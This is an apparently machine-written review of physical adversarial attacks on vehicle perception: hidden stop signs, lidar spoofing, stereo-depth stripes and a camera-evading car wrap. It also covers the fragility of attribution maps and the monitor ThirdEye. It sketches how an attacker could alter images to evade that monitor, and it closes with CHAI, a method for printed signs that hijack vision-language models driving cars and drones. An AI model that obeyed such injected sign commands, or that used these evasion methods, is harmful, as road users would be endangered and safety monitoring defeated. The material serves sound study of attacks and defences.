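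### Sign attacks on cars that people can buy

Tests on a single car cannot show whether an attack works on cars in general, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent models from unnamed best-selling US brands. Each car shows the driver the signs it recognises. One recognises only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

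The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt's team. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers computed the patterns on two public detectors and relied on them also working on the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five sign functions made 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park in bright afternoon light. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

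In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, it succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar networks. The published rates also did not predict which attacks would work. The attack by Eykholt's team had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, but was one of the two that succeeded. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success on a commercial vehicle. The failures were probably not caused by errors in reproducing the attacks, because the reproduced versions did about as well as the published ones, or better, on the original test networks.

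One likely cause is that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a car a sign for one second, hid the sign for a minute and then drove past the spot. The car still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work the whole time the camera could recognise the sign.

Suppose a car approaches a sign for five seconds, one second of clear view is enough for it to remember the sign, and an attack has a 50% chance of hiding the sign in each second. The chance of hiding it throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An attack that makes the car recognise a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, so with the same 50% chance each second, its overall chance is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Both attacks would have a 50% success rate when averaged over the frames. The calculation treats the seconds as independent, so 3% is too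 low if an attack that works in one second tends to work in the next.

With a formula of this kind, the average success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%, even against the networks they were designed for. By this reasoning, false signs would be the easier attack, but the team did not try any on the cars.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car the attacks misled does remember stop signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues could not inspect the software, and they leave open whether carmakers tune recognition differently for different signs.

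The slow speed also gave the attacks more chances to fail, because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph and less than four at 30 mph. The team estimates that its results apply to a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate includes every car sold by five brands, although the team tested one model each from four of them.

### From a wrong answer to an unsafe manoeuvre

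People often confuse spoofing a network, faking a sensor's signal, and making a vehicle act unsafely. An error in the network or sensor makes the vehicle drive unsafely only if nothing between the network and the brakes stops it. For example, a sign can be missing from the dashboard without causing an accident.

Lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, is a common target for faked signals. An attacker can send pulses that make the sensor record points where nothing stands. Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that false points alone did not lead the network that groups points into objects to report an obstacle. When they chose the points to mislead that network as well, about 75% of attempts succeeded. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes another attack that involves both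 the sensor and the network, in which an inconspicuous dotted sticker on the camera itself misleads the network without any change to the scene.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) traced how detection errors affect a car's braking. They filmed altered stop signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then fed detections at those rates to a simulated car with a tracker (which follows objects from frame to frame), a planner and a controller. The car drove towards a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

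The car never overran the stop line, although one attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector. The reason is the distance at which the attacks worked. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and a hard deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is 15 metres, so the car must detect the sign before it gets that close. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker also keeps following an object when the detector briefly misses it. In one setting that the team tested, it accepts an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after 40 consecutive misses, which is two seconds at 20 frames per second.

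The 71.2% is also less impressive than it looks. It is an average over nine distance bands, and beyond 20 metres the detector never found the unaltered sign either. Counted the same way, an unaltered sign would have scored about 66%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, focusing on the distances from which a car can still stop. The table gives results for the speeds at which the simulated car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

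| Detector | Attack | Average success against the detector | Runs in which the car overran the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | As published | 71.2% | 0% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | As published | 53.3% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| YOLO v3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | As published | 41.0% | 0% at all three speeds |
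| YOLO v5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph (after a further change), 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

An attack on YOLO v5 with an average success rate of 62.3% made the car overrun the line in every run at 35 mph. Against YOLO v2, the average success rate was higher, at 71.2%, but the attack had no effect at 25 mph. The average is little guide to the danger unless one knows at which distances the detector fails.

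In some published attacks, the rest of the vehicle's system did not correct the detector's error. In simulation, a car hit a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. The simulated car relied only on camera detections. A real vehicle with radar or lidar might still detect a person the camera's detector missed.

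### Patches along the edge of a sign

Stickers across the middle of a sign are easy to notice. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, December 2025) describes patches that form a narrow ring along the sign's edge, match the colours around them, and leave the number or symbol uncovered. In digital tests on 265 pictures of traffic signs, the patches' highest success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%.

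The physical test used altered signs printed on A4 paper and photographed in daylight with a phone, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, either straight on or 15 degrees to one side. The photographs were then cropped. The patches misled the classifier they were made for in 78.3% of cases, and three other classifiers in 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7%. All four had recognised the unaltered prints. The success rate changed little with angle but fell with distance.

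A4 paper is 21 centimetres wide and a US stop sign about 76, so a print that fills the sheet looks as large from 1.5 metres as a real stop sign does from about 5.4 metres, which is too close for a car at 30 mph to stop. The experiment shows that a patch can mislead a classifier without covering the middle of the sign, and that it still works after being printed and photographed. It did not use a detector or a vehicle, and it did not show whether the patches work at the distances that matter for braking.

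### Stripes that change the apparent distance

Some vehicles, drones and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one does. A program matches each point in the left picture with the same point in the right and measures the shift in pixels. The distance is the gap between the cameras times their focal length (also in pixels), divided by the shift.

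With cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 30 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the program may match a stripe in the left picture with the wrong one in the right, because neighbouring stripes look the same. A measured shift of 40 pixels would make the object seem 7.5 metres away, and a shift of 20 would make it seem 15 metres away. This resembles a near-tie between two classes, because two answers fit the pictures almost equally well.

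Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The camera recorded the projected light correctly, so this was spoofing and not a faked signal. A small pattern in the right place can be enough. The university's September announcement gives no success rates. The researchers will present the study at a computer security conference in November.

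Earlier work supports the basic finding, though the texture's design matters. In *DepthVanish* (2025), simple repeated textures that misled depth estimates in digital tests did poorly as printed patches, while textures separated by regular gaps, which formed stripes, also misled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a ground robot with cameras mounted at SUV height drove towards patches and stopped two metres away. Because the robot had no lidar, the researchers compared its depth estimates with calculated distances rather than measured ones. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports a texture that blends a whole object into its background. When tested on a complete set of driving software, the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

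Rampazzi's team also developed defences. They changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid settling on a wrong match, and modified neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi prefers modifying the networks to training them on more examples of problematic patterns, because the ambiguity comes from the way two cameras measure depth. The fooling-image experiments support her view, since a network retrained on one style of picture learned to reject that style.

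### The car that a camera did not classify

In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris past a Flock surveillance camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. A vinyl wrap with a garish computer-generated pattern covered the car. Flock's products read number plates and also identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, Swearingen said he had run around 31 million tests beforehand, and that the camera captured the car but did not classify it as one.

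TechSpot quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective," but the evidence so far is one public test. When Carscoops reported the result, the media company that presented the car had not released its video, and Swearingen was raising money for the project. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he had tested, but that a pattern that beats one often fails against several others. This is the main difficulty, and the commercial sign tests ran into it too.

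The camera still records the wrapped car, so a person watching the footage can see it, though an automatic search for vehicles might miss it. The effect on surveillance is therefore modest, but a driving system that failed in the same way could overlook a car in its path. It is unknown whether this pattern would cause that failure, and other sensors might detect the car anyway.

### How much danger the attacks pose

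The evidence that these attacks are dangerous goes beyond laboratory scores. Patterns computed without access to a production car's software hid stop signs from the car in every run, and a projected pattern made a vehicle ahead seem close enough to trigger braking. An unexpected hard stop can endanger the traffic behind. The simulations also suggest that many published attacks failed because they were designed to fool a detector rather than a vehicle, a flaw that a determined attacker could correct. Driving systems built on vision-language models may be open to another attack, because these models may follow commands printed on signs.

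Sceptics can point first to the 28 combinations that had no effect. Most of the successful attacks were at short distances or low speeds, in simulations, or against networks that the attackers could inspect, and none of these works reports a crash on a public road. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) added that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works against every network, from every distance and angle.

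However, drivers and road crews notice a fallen sign and may get it put back. A patch that people overlook can stay up for months, which is why Ji and colleagues worked so hard on concealment. Even so, the objection is persuasive for hidden signs, where the commercial results are also weak.

It is much weaker against errors of depth. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the confusing pattern without any attacker. The mechanisms that protect a car against hidden signs may not help here, because a memory or tracker that bridges a brief miss can also preserve a brief false detection. In the tracker setting described above, four consecutive frames, or a fifth of a second, are enough for the car to accept an object that is not there.

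## What attribution maps show when the classifier is wrong or near a boundary

When a car brakes for an object that is not there, its engineers may compute an attribution map to find out which part of the image caused the error. They should read the map with care, because a small change to the input can reverse the attribution without changing the output. For example, let *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂). For the inputs (1.01, 1.00), the output is 1.01, and a gradient map attributes it entirely to *x*₁, because a slight change to *x*₁ changes the output by the same amount, while a slight change to *x*₂ does nothing. For the inputs (1.00, 1.01), the output is still 1.01, but the map attributes it entirely to *x*₂.

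Both maps are correct, since each describes what a tiny change would do at its own input. The first map does not imply that *x*₂ has no effect on the function's output at other inputs, even very similar ones.

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at many points on a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual one. Its inventors designed it for scores that level off. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function 1 − e^(−5*x*), which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 although its gradient at 1 is only 0.034. Integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993. It does not help with the maximum, because *x*₁ is the larger number all the way from (0, 0) to (1.01, 1.00) and so still gets the whole 1.01 of credit. The credit also still flips for the second pair of inputs.

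Shapley values are much steadier. If 0 stands for an absent feature, *x*₁ gets 0.51 and *x*₂ gets 0.50 for the first pair, and the two figures swap for the second. But for the first pair, this credits *x*₂ with almost half of the output even though a small change to *x*₂ has no effect. The better answer depends on whether the user wants to know the effect of small changes or of removing a feature altogether.

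The credit flips along the line where *x*₁ equals *x*₂. This line is a crease, where the output is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. The answer stays the same across the line, so it is not a decision boundary. In a ReLU network, such creases separate the regions in which every score is linear. The gradient map is constant within a region and jumps at a crease.

### Moving the map while the answer stays the same

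Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for the same effect in real classifiers. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They required the label to stay the same, and the confidence hardly changed. They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which takes the difference between the input's score and a reference input's score and passes it back through the layers.

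Random noise of 8 steps disturbed the maps from all three methods. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. Alterations designed to change the map disrupted it far more. One kind lowered the scores of the top pixels, and another moved the centre of the map as far as possible from its original position. With a third, the network still correctly labelled a trailer truck, but the map highlighted the cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt, and maps for the small CIFAR-10 pictures were more resistant than those for the larger ImageNet ones.

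Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the attribution maps, so most of the reshuffling was local. Someone looking at a blurred heatmap might not notice it, but a program that uses only the top pixels would be badly affected.

Explanations that point to training pictures were also fragile. Influence functions estimate which training examples would most affect the network's error on a given picture if they were given more or less weight in training. Across 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, an alteration of 8 steps kept, on average, only two of the five most influential training pictures in the top five. In one case, the network became more confident that a sunflower was a sunflower, while the most influential training pictures changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

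Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the map that an altered image would produce. They tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, a standard network, running 100 trials per method with pairs of ImageNet photographs. In each trial, they computed the map of one photograph, then altered the other in a few thousand small steps until its map looked like the first photograph's map. Each step reduced the sum of two penalties, one for the difference between the current map and the target and one for any change in the network's outputs.

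The method could make a picture of a dog produce the map of a cat, or make a map display the words "this explanation was manipulated". The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. The network's label never changed, and the median change in its outputs was around 0.001. Three other networks gave similar results. A developer can also build a model that displays an innocent explanation without altering any picture.

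In *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, Chang and Lipson (2019) contrast the two kinds of attack. An adversarial example pushes a picture across a decision boundary, whereas an attack on the explanation moves it along a contour on the same side. They write that the network classifies an altered picture of a monarch butterfly, whose map highlights the background, because of some green leaves. Taken literally, this claim is too strong. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the map still correctly measures the network's sensitivity at the altered picture, and they attribute the fragility to the network, whose sensitivity changes so abruptly. This defends the method's mathematics but does little to help a doctor who wants to know where to take a biopsy.

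### Curvature, and what smoothing repairs

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. The images that give a class the same score form a surface in image space, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface is flat, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so the map does not change. Where the surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot while the score stays constant.

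"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" considers the surface formed by all pictures that produce the same network output. It proves that the gradient maps of two pictures on this surface, each scaled to length 1, differ by at most the surface's greatest curvature multiplied by the distance between the pictures along it. The proof applies to smooth networks, where the gradient does not shrink to zero. Distance along a winding surface can be much greater than straight-line distance, so two pictures that look identical can have very different maps.

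In high-dimensional images, many small changes add up, both in attacks on the attribution map and in attacks on the classifier's answer. Ghorbani and colleagues checked whether the two attacks also push an image in the same direction. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the angle between the direction that changed the map fastest and the direction that changed the score fastest. The two directions can be perpendicular, so an image can be altered to change the map with little effect on the score, or the reverse.

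Curvature is infinite at a crease, so Dombrowski and colleagues round off the creases. They still classify with the original network, but when computing the map they replace each ReLU with softplus, (1/β) × log(1 + e^(β*z*)), where *z* is the ReLU's input. Softplus is almost identical to the ReLU when β is large and bends more gently when β is small. The limit on how far the map can change is proportional to β.

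The maximum of two numbers shows both the benefit and the drawback. It equals *x*₂ + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), so the same replacement works. The table gives the results for the inputs (1.01, 1.00).

| β | Credit to *x*₁ | Credit to *x*₂ | Output of the rounded function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 100% | 0% | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.013 |
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 1.70 |

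The credits swap for (1.00, 1.01), so with β = 1 the map barely changes between the two pairs. But the map is steadier because it describes the rounded function, which outputs 1.70 where the real one outputs 1.01.

In the experiments, a β of around one worked well. Smoothing recovered the original maps from the manipulated pictures for all the methods tested. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, which is considerably harder but not impossible. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture, typically 10 to 50, gave similar protection but took longer to compute. Neither technique makes the network less sensitive, and a steady map can still highlight something the network hardly uses.

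### When the decision boundary bends

A crease can change the map even when the classifier gives the same answer for all nearby inputs. Near a decision boundary, the boundary's shape also affects how much one input's map reveals about similar inputs. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, give the example of a classifier that makes a medical diagnosis from cholesterol level and sodium intake. Patients A and B have similar values and get the same diagnosis, but the boundary near them is very irregular, and the main factor according to the gradient differs between them. A smoother boundary would make the two explanations more consistent.

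Attribution maps become unstable where the boundary bends within the range of inputs that a user would consider similar. Being close to the boundary is not enough to cause this. A linear classifier has a straight boundary and the same gradient everywhere, so its map is as stable for a borderline patient as for any other.

Hill and colleagues use this to estimate how uncertain an explanation is. Their method collects points on the decision boundary and measures the distances between them along it. If two points are one unit apart in a straight line, the distance along a straight boundary is also 1, but along a winding one it might be 3. The method converts each distance *d* into a similarity, e^(−λ*d*), with an adjustable λ. With λ = 1, the similarity is 0.37 for the straight boundary and 0.05 for the winding one. To compare two patients, the method averages the similarity over many pairs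 of boundary points, giving more weight to points near each patient. Hill and colleagues proved that bending a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers this weighted average.

A statistical technique called Gaussian process regression then uses the explanations for other patients as evidence about the explanation for this one. Those explanations are less informative when the nearby boundary is complex, so the uncertainty is higher. The method also allows for noise in the explanations. LIME, for instance, samples randomly and may produce a different explanation each time, so a user can run it repeatedly to see how much the results vary.

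For a muddy stop sign, a high uncertainty would give an engineer reason not to draw conclusions from a single map, even if the label were correct. She could not use it to judge whether the map was faithful, because its formula uses the inputs, the boundary and the noise, but not the content of the explanations. Two methods without random noise would therefore get the same uncertainty under the same settings, even if their maps contradicted each other or one of them had little to do with the network.

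### Maps that barely depend on the network

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, can fail to reflect what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this problem. In the first, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones (in all layers at once, in one layer at a time, or in progressively more layers) and compare the maps before and after. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot show what it learned. By contrast, a gradient map of the linear function *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ does depend on the weights, because the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂).

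In the second test, researchers train another network of the same design on the same pictures with shuffled labels. Any connection between the pictures and their labels is accidental, so this network's maps should differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradient maps passed both tests. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM depended on neither the weights nor the training data. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the layers. Selvaraju and colleagues combined it with Grad-CAM's coarser map to make guided Grad-CAM.

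These attribution methods produce crisp outlines that look convincing, but so does a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all. If a network mislabels a stop sign because of the pole behind it, a map that traces edges will still show the sign's octagonal outline.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of the weight test depends on the pictures. Its own version used pictures with more than one object, and trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit, so the relevant object was known for each network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Each highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. The paper concludes that these tests offer no reason to prefer one method to the other. The conflict may arise because, in a photograph of a single object,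 a map that traces edges looks much the same as a map that finds the relevant object.

Passing the tests proves little, because a map that changed at random with every change to the weights would also pass. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Some papers still overlook this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier with built-in maps, randomised the weights layer by layer and found that the new maps had little in common with the originals. This result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, but the paper took it as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses.

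### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which supporters of these methods usually count as strengths.

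Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a user can do no better than random guessing when inferring from attributions how a model behaves near an input. For example, the user may want to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Among other things, the theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

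For example, suppose two models each take a single feature, whose value is 1 and whose reference value is 0. Model A outputs the feature itself. Model B's output rises from 0 to a peak of 2 when the feature is 0.5, then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 when the feature is 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But raising the feature to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.8, a difference the attribution doesn't show. The linearity assumption extends the argument to models with many features.

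The theorem therefore rules out a very common reading of these maps, that a positive score means more of the feature would raise the output. It also undermines using these scores to prove that a model ignores an irrelevant feature. Sarpong and Commey also conclude that disagreement between attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable and not a defect of any particular method.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete and would correctly give a slope of 1 for A and −2 for B. It also does not estimate how often attributions mislead people about networks trained on real data, because it concerns the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. In the example, a single run with the feature at 1.1 would distinguish A from B.

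### Irrelevant cues that maps exposed

Despite these limits, attribution maps have revealed serious faults that accuracy scores did not. The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of classifier, not a deep neural network, trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard photo collection. It recognised horses well. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the classifier, step by step, until each pixel has a share. For many horse pictures, the map highlighted text in the bottom corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

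The researchers then tested the explanation by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and had the same tags, so relying on the tag had raised the classifier's test score.

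To find such shortcuts without looking at thousands of maps, they used a program that computed a map for every picture in a class, shrank the maps to a common size and grouped similar ones. The groups of horse maps included some where the classifier relied on a horse and rider, some where it relied on the tag, and some where it relied on hurdles and other things found at riding events.

This evidence is stronger than a single map for two reasons. First, random instability would be unlikely to highlight the same corner in picture after picture. Second, the editing confirmed the explanation without relying on any attribution method. The editing mattered more because a method that always traces edges could also produce a consistent but misleading pattern.

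*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy and colleagues, 2020) computes LRP heatmaps for pictures that a network gets wrong and groups the heatmaps by similarity. The idea is that pictures which fail for the same reason will have similar heatmaps, even if they look different. An engineer can inspect a few pictures from each group, work out what they have in common, and get more pictures of that kind for training.

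One of the systems studied works out which way a driver is looking. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) reports that Fahmy and colleagues used the groups to retrain this system, and in later work passed the failures to a program that searches for further test cases. The grouping suggests causes but does not prove them. If every picture in a group shows half-closed eyes, the engineer still has to test whether they cause the error, since the pictures may also share a head position or poor light.

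### Maps and internal signals as a warning

Software can also monitor attribution maps automatically. Stocco and colleagues built ThirdEye, which raises an alarm when a driving network's maps become unusual. The network, Nvidia's DAVE-2, takes a picture of the road and outputs a steering angle. During normal driving, its maps mainly highlight the edges of the lane. In one example, much of the highlighting had shifted to the background shortly before the car left the road.

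ThirdEye computes a SmoothGrad map for each picture and reduces it to a single number. Stocco and colleagues tried three methods. The first averages the map's brightness, the second measures how much the map changes between consecutive pictures, and the third uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a map and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on maps from normal drives rebuilds unfamiliar maps poorly, so a large error is a warning sign. For all three methods, ThirdEye sets the alarm at a level that only 5% of the numbers from normal drives exceed.

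Stocco and colleagues ran the tests in a driving simulator with a car moving at 30 mph. It drove 51 laps in rain, snow, fog or darkness, conditions absent from the network's training data, and 20 laps in sunshine using networks with deliberate faults, such as those caused by mislabelled training data. The car failed 349 times, for example by leaving the road. They compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, which detects unusual camera images without using information from inside the driving network. The table gives averages for alarms one, two and three seconds before a failure. ThirdEye's results use the change between consecutive maps, one of its best settings.

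| Cause of failure | Failures predicted by ThirdEye | Share of ThirdEye's alarms that were correct | Failures predicted by SelfOracle | Share of SelfOracle's alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Moderate weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Faulty network | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| All | 99% | 44% | 86% | 31% |

ThirdEye's clearest advantage was with faulty networks. In sunshine the camera pictures look normal until the car is already off the road, so a monitor that uses only the pictures has little evidence of a fault. ThirdEye's warning also came three seconds ahead, which is early enough to be useful because a car at 30 mph travels about 40 metres in that time.

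ThirdEye's main weakness is false alarms. More than half of its alarms were wrong, and even the intended false-alarm rate of 5% would be too high in practice. It checks one-second stretches of driving, so a 5% rate means about 180 false alarms in an hour of normal driving. A stricter threshold would reduce them but miss more failures. The study also used only one driving network, one simulator and one kind of map.

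ThirdEye is consistent with the evidence that maps are unstable. It needs the maps to look different when the network is likely to fail, but they do not have to explain accurately why the network steers left. The setting in the table even uses instability as the signal, raising an alarm when the map changes too much from one picture to the next.

Researchers have looked for similar signals in vision-language models. *PIP* (2024) detects adversarial examples by asking the model an unrelated question about the picture, such as whether it contains a clock. A simple classifier then examines the model's attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. The paper reports that this caught more than 98% of the altered pictures. *HiddenDetect* (2025) found that these models' internal activity differs when a prompt is unsafe, and used this to detect attempts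 to make a model ignore its safety rules. Detecting unsafe prompts is a different problem from detecting spoofed pictures, because a model can recognise a harmful request and still be wrong about what is in a picture.

An attacker might try to evade a monitor like ThirdEye, as Carlini and Wagner did with earlier detectors. The attacker could adapt Dombrowski and colleagues' procedure to look for an alteration that changes the steering angle while keeping the map close to that of a normal drive. ThirdEye's tests included no attacker, so it is unknown whether such an alteration would keep working on a moving car, where the picture and the map change with every frame.

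## Written reasons given by vision-language models

Readers of a heatmap have to work out what the highlighted pixels mean. A driving system built on a vision-language model can instead output a sentence, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", along with its planned path. People understand the sentence at once, but it may be unfaithful to how the system chose the path.

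### How a model produces a reason and a path

The chip maker NVIDIA described one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It takes in pictures from several cameras and a record of the car's recent movement. A vision-language model uses these to write a short reason, with each word based on the pictures and the words before it. A second network, called the action expert, then produces the car's path as 64 points, one for every tenth of a second.

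*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert in the Alpamayo models uses the vision-language model's stored intermediate results for the pictures, the movement record and the written reason. It can therefore take information about a pedestrian directly from the pictures when it plans the path, whether or not the written reason mentions her.

The basic training also treats the two outputs separately. The vision-language model learns to reproduce reference reasons word by word, and the action expert learns to reproduce recorded paths. If drivers usually slow down for pedestrians and the reference reasons usually mention them, the system can learn both patterns without learning to derive the path from the reason. The written reason will be equally fluent whether or not the path depends on it. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some other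 designs in which the text and the path come from the same visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

### The developers' case

*Alpamayo-R1* argues for written reasons because software could check them while the car is driving, people could read them, and developers could use them as an extra training signal. NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning in difficult cases than with a version that outputs only a path. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA also added reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, partly to make the paths match the reasons, and reports that this improved consistency between them by 37%.

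These results are evidence that reasons can improve driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call such reasoning functional, but it need not be faithful. They used 200 driving samples to compare Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether each reason fitted the scene. After reinforcement learning, the model often planned better paths even where its reasons were no better or were worse. This is limited evidence from one round of ratings, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasons and paths inconclusive.

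### Signs that give orders

Vision-language models can read text in a picture, so an attacker can try to give them orders with a printed sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, presents a method for designing such signs. Unlike the stickers and patches that disrupt sign recognition, these signs carry words anyone can read.

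The method first has a language model propose short commands, tries them on the target model, and feeds the results back to improve the proposals. A search program then tests combinations of wording and colour, concentrating on those that work best across several pictures. The attacker only needs to query the target model, although the study assumes the attacker also knows the instructions the vehicle's makers gave the model.

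Burbano and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5. In one task, a drone had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing, and in another, a drone had to find a police car. For driving, they used DriveLM, a system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about images from six cameras, ending with what the car should do. They also put printed signs in front of a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another robotic car.

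GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 81.8% of the time with DriveLM and 72.8% of the time in the landing task on the pictures used to design the signs. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reported 68.1% for landing, but the paper's current version gives 72.8%. The table gives the results for new pictures.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
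|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

With DriveLM, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer for a third of the pictures even without a sign, so the sign accounts for much less than the full 51.3%. GPT-4o was more accurate without signs but easier to mislead with them. Burbano and colleagues think this is because it reads text better.

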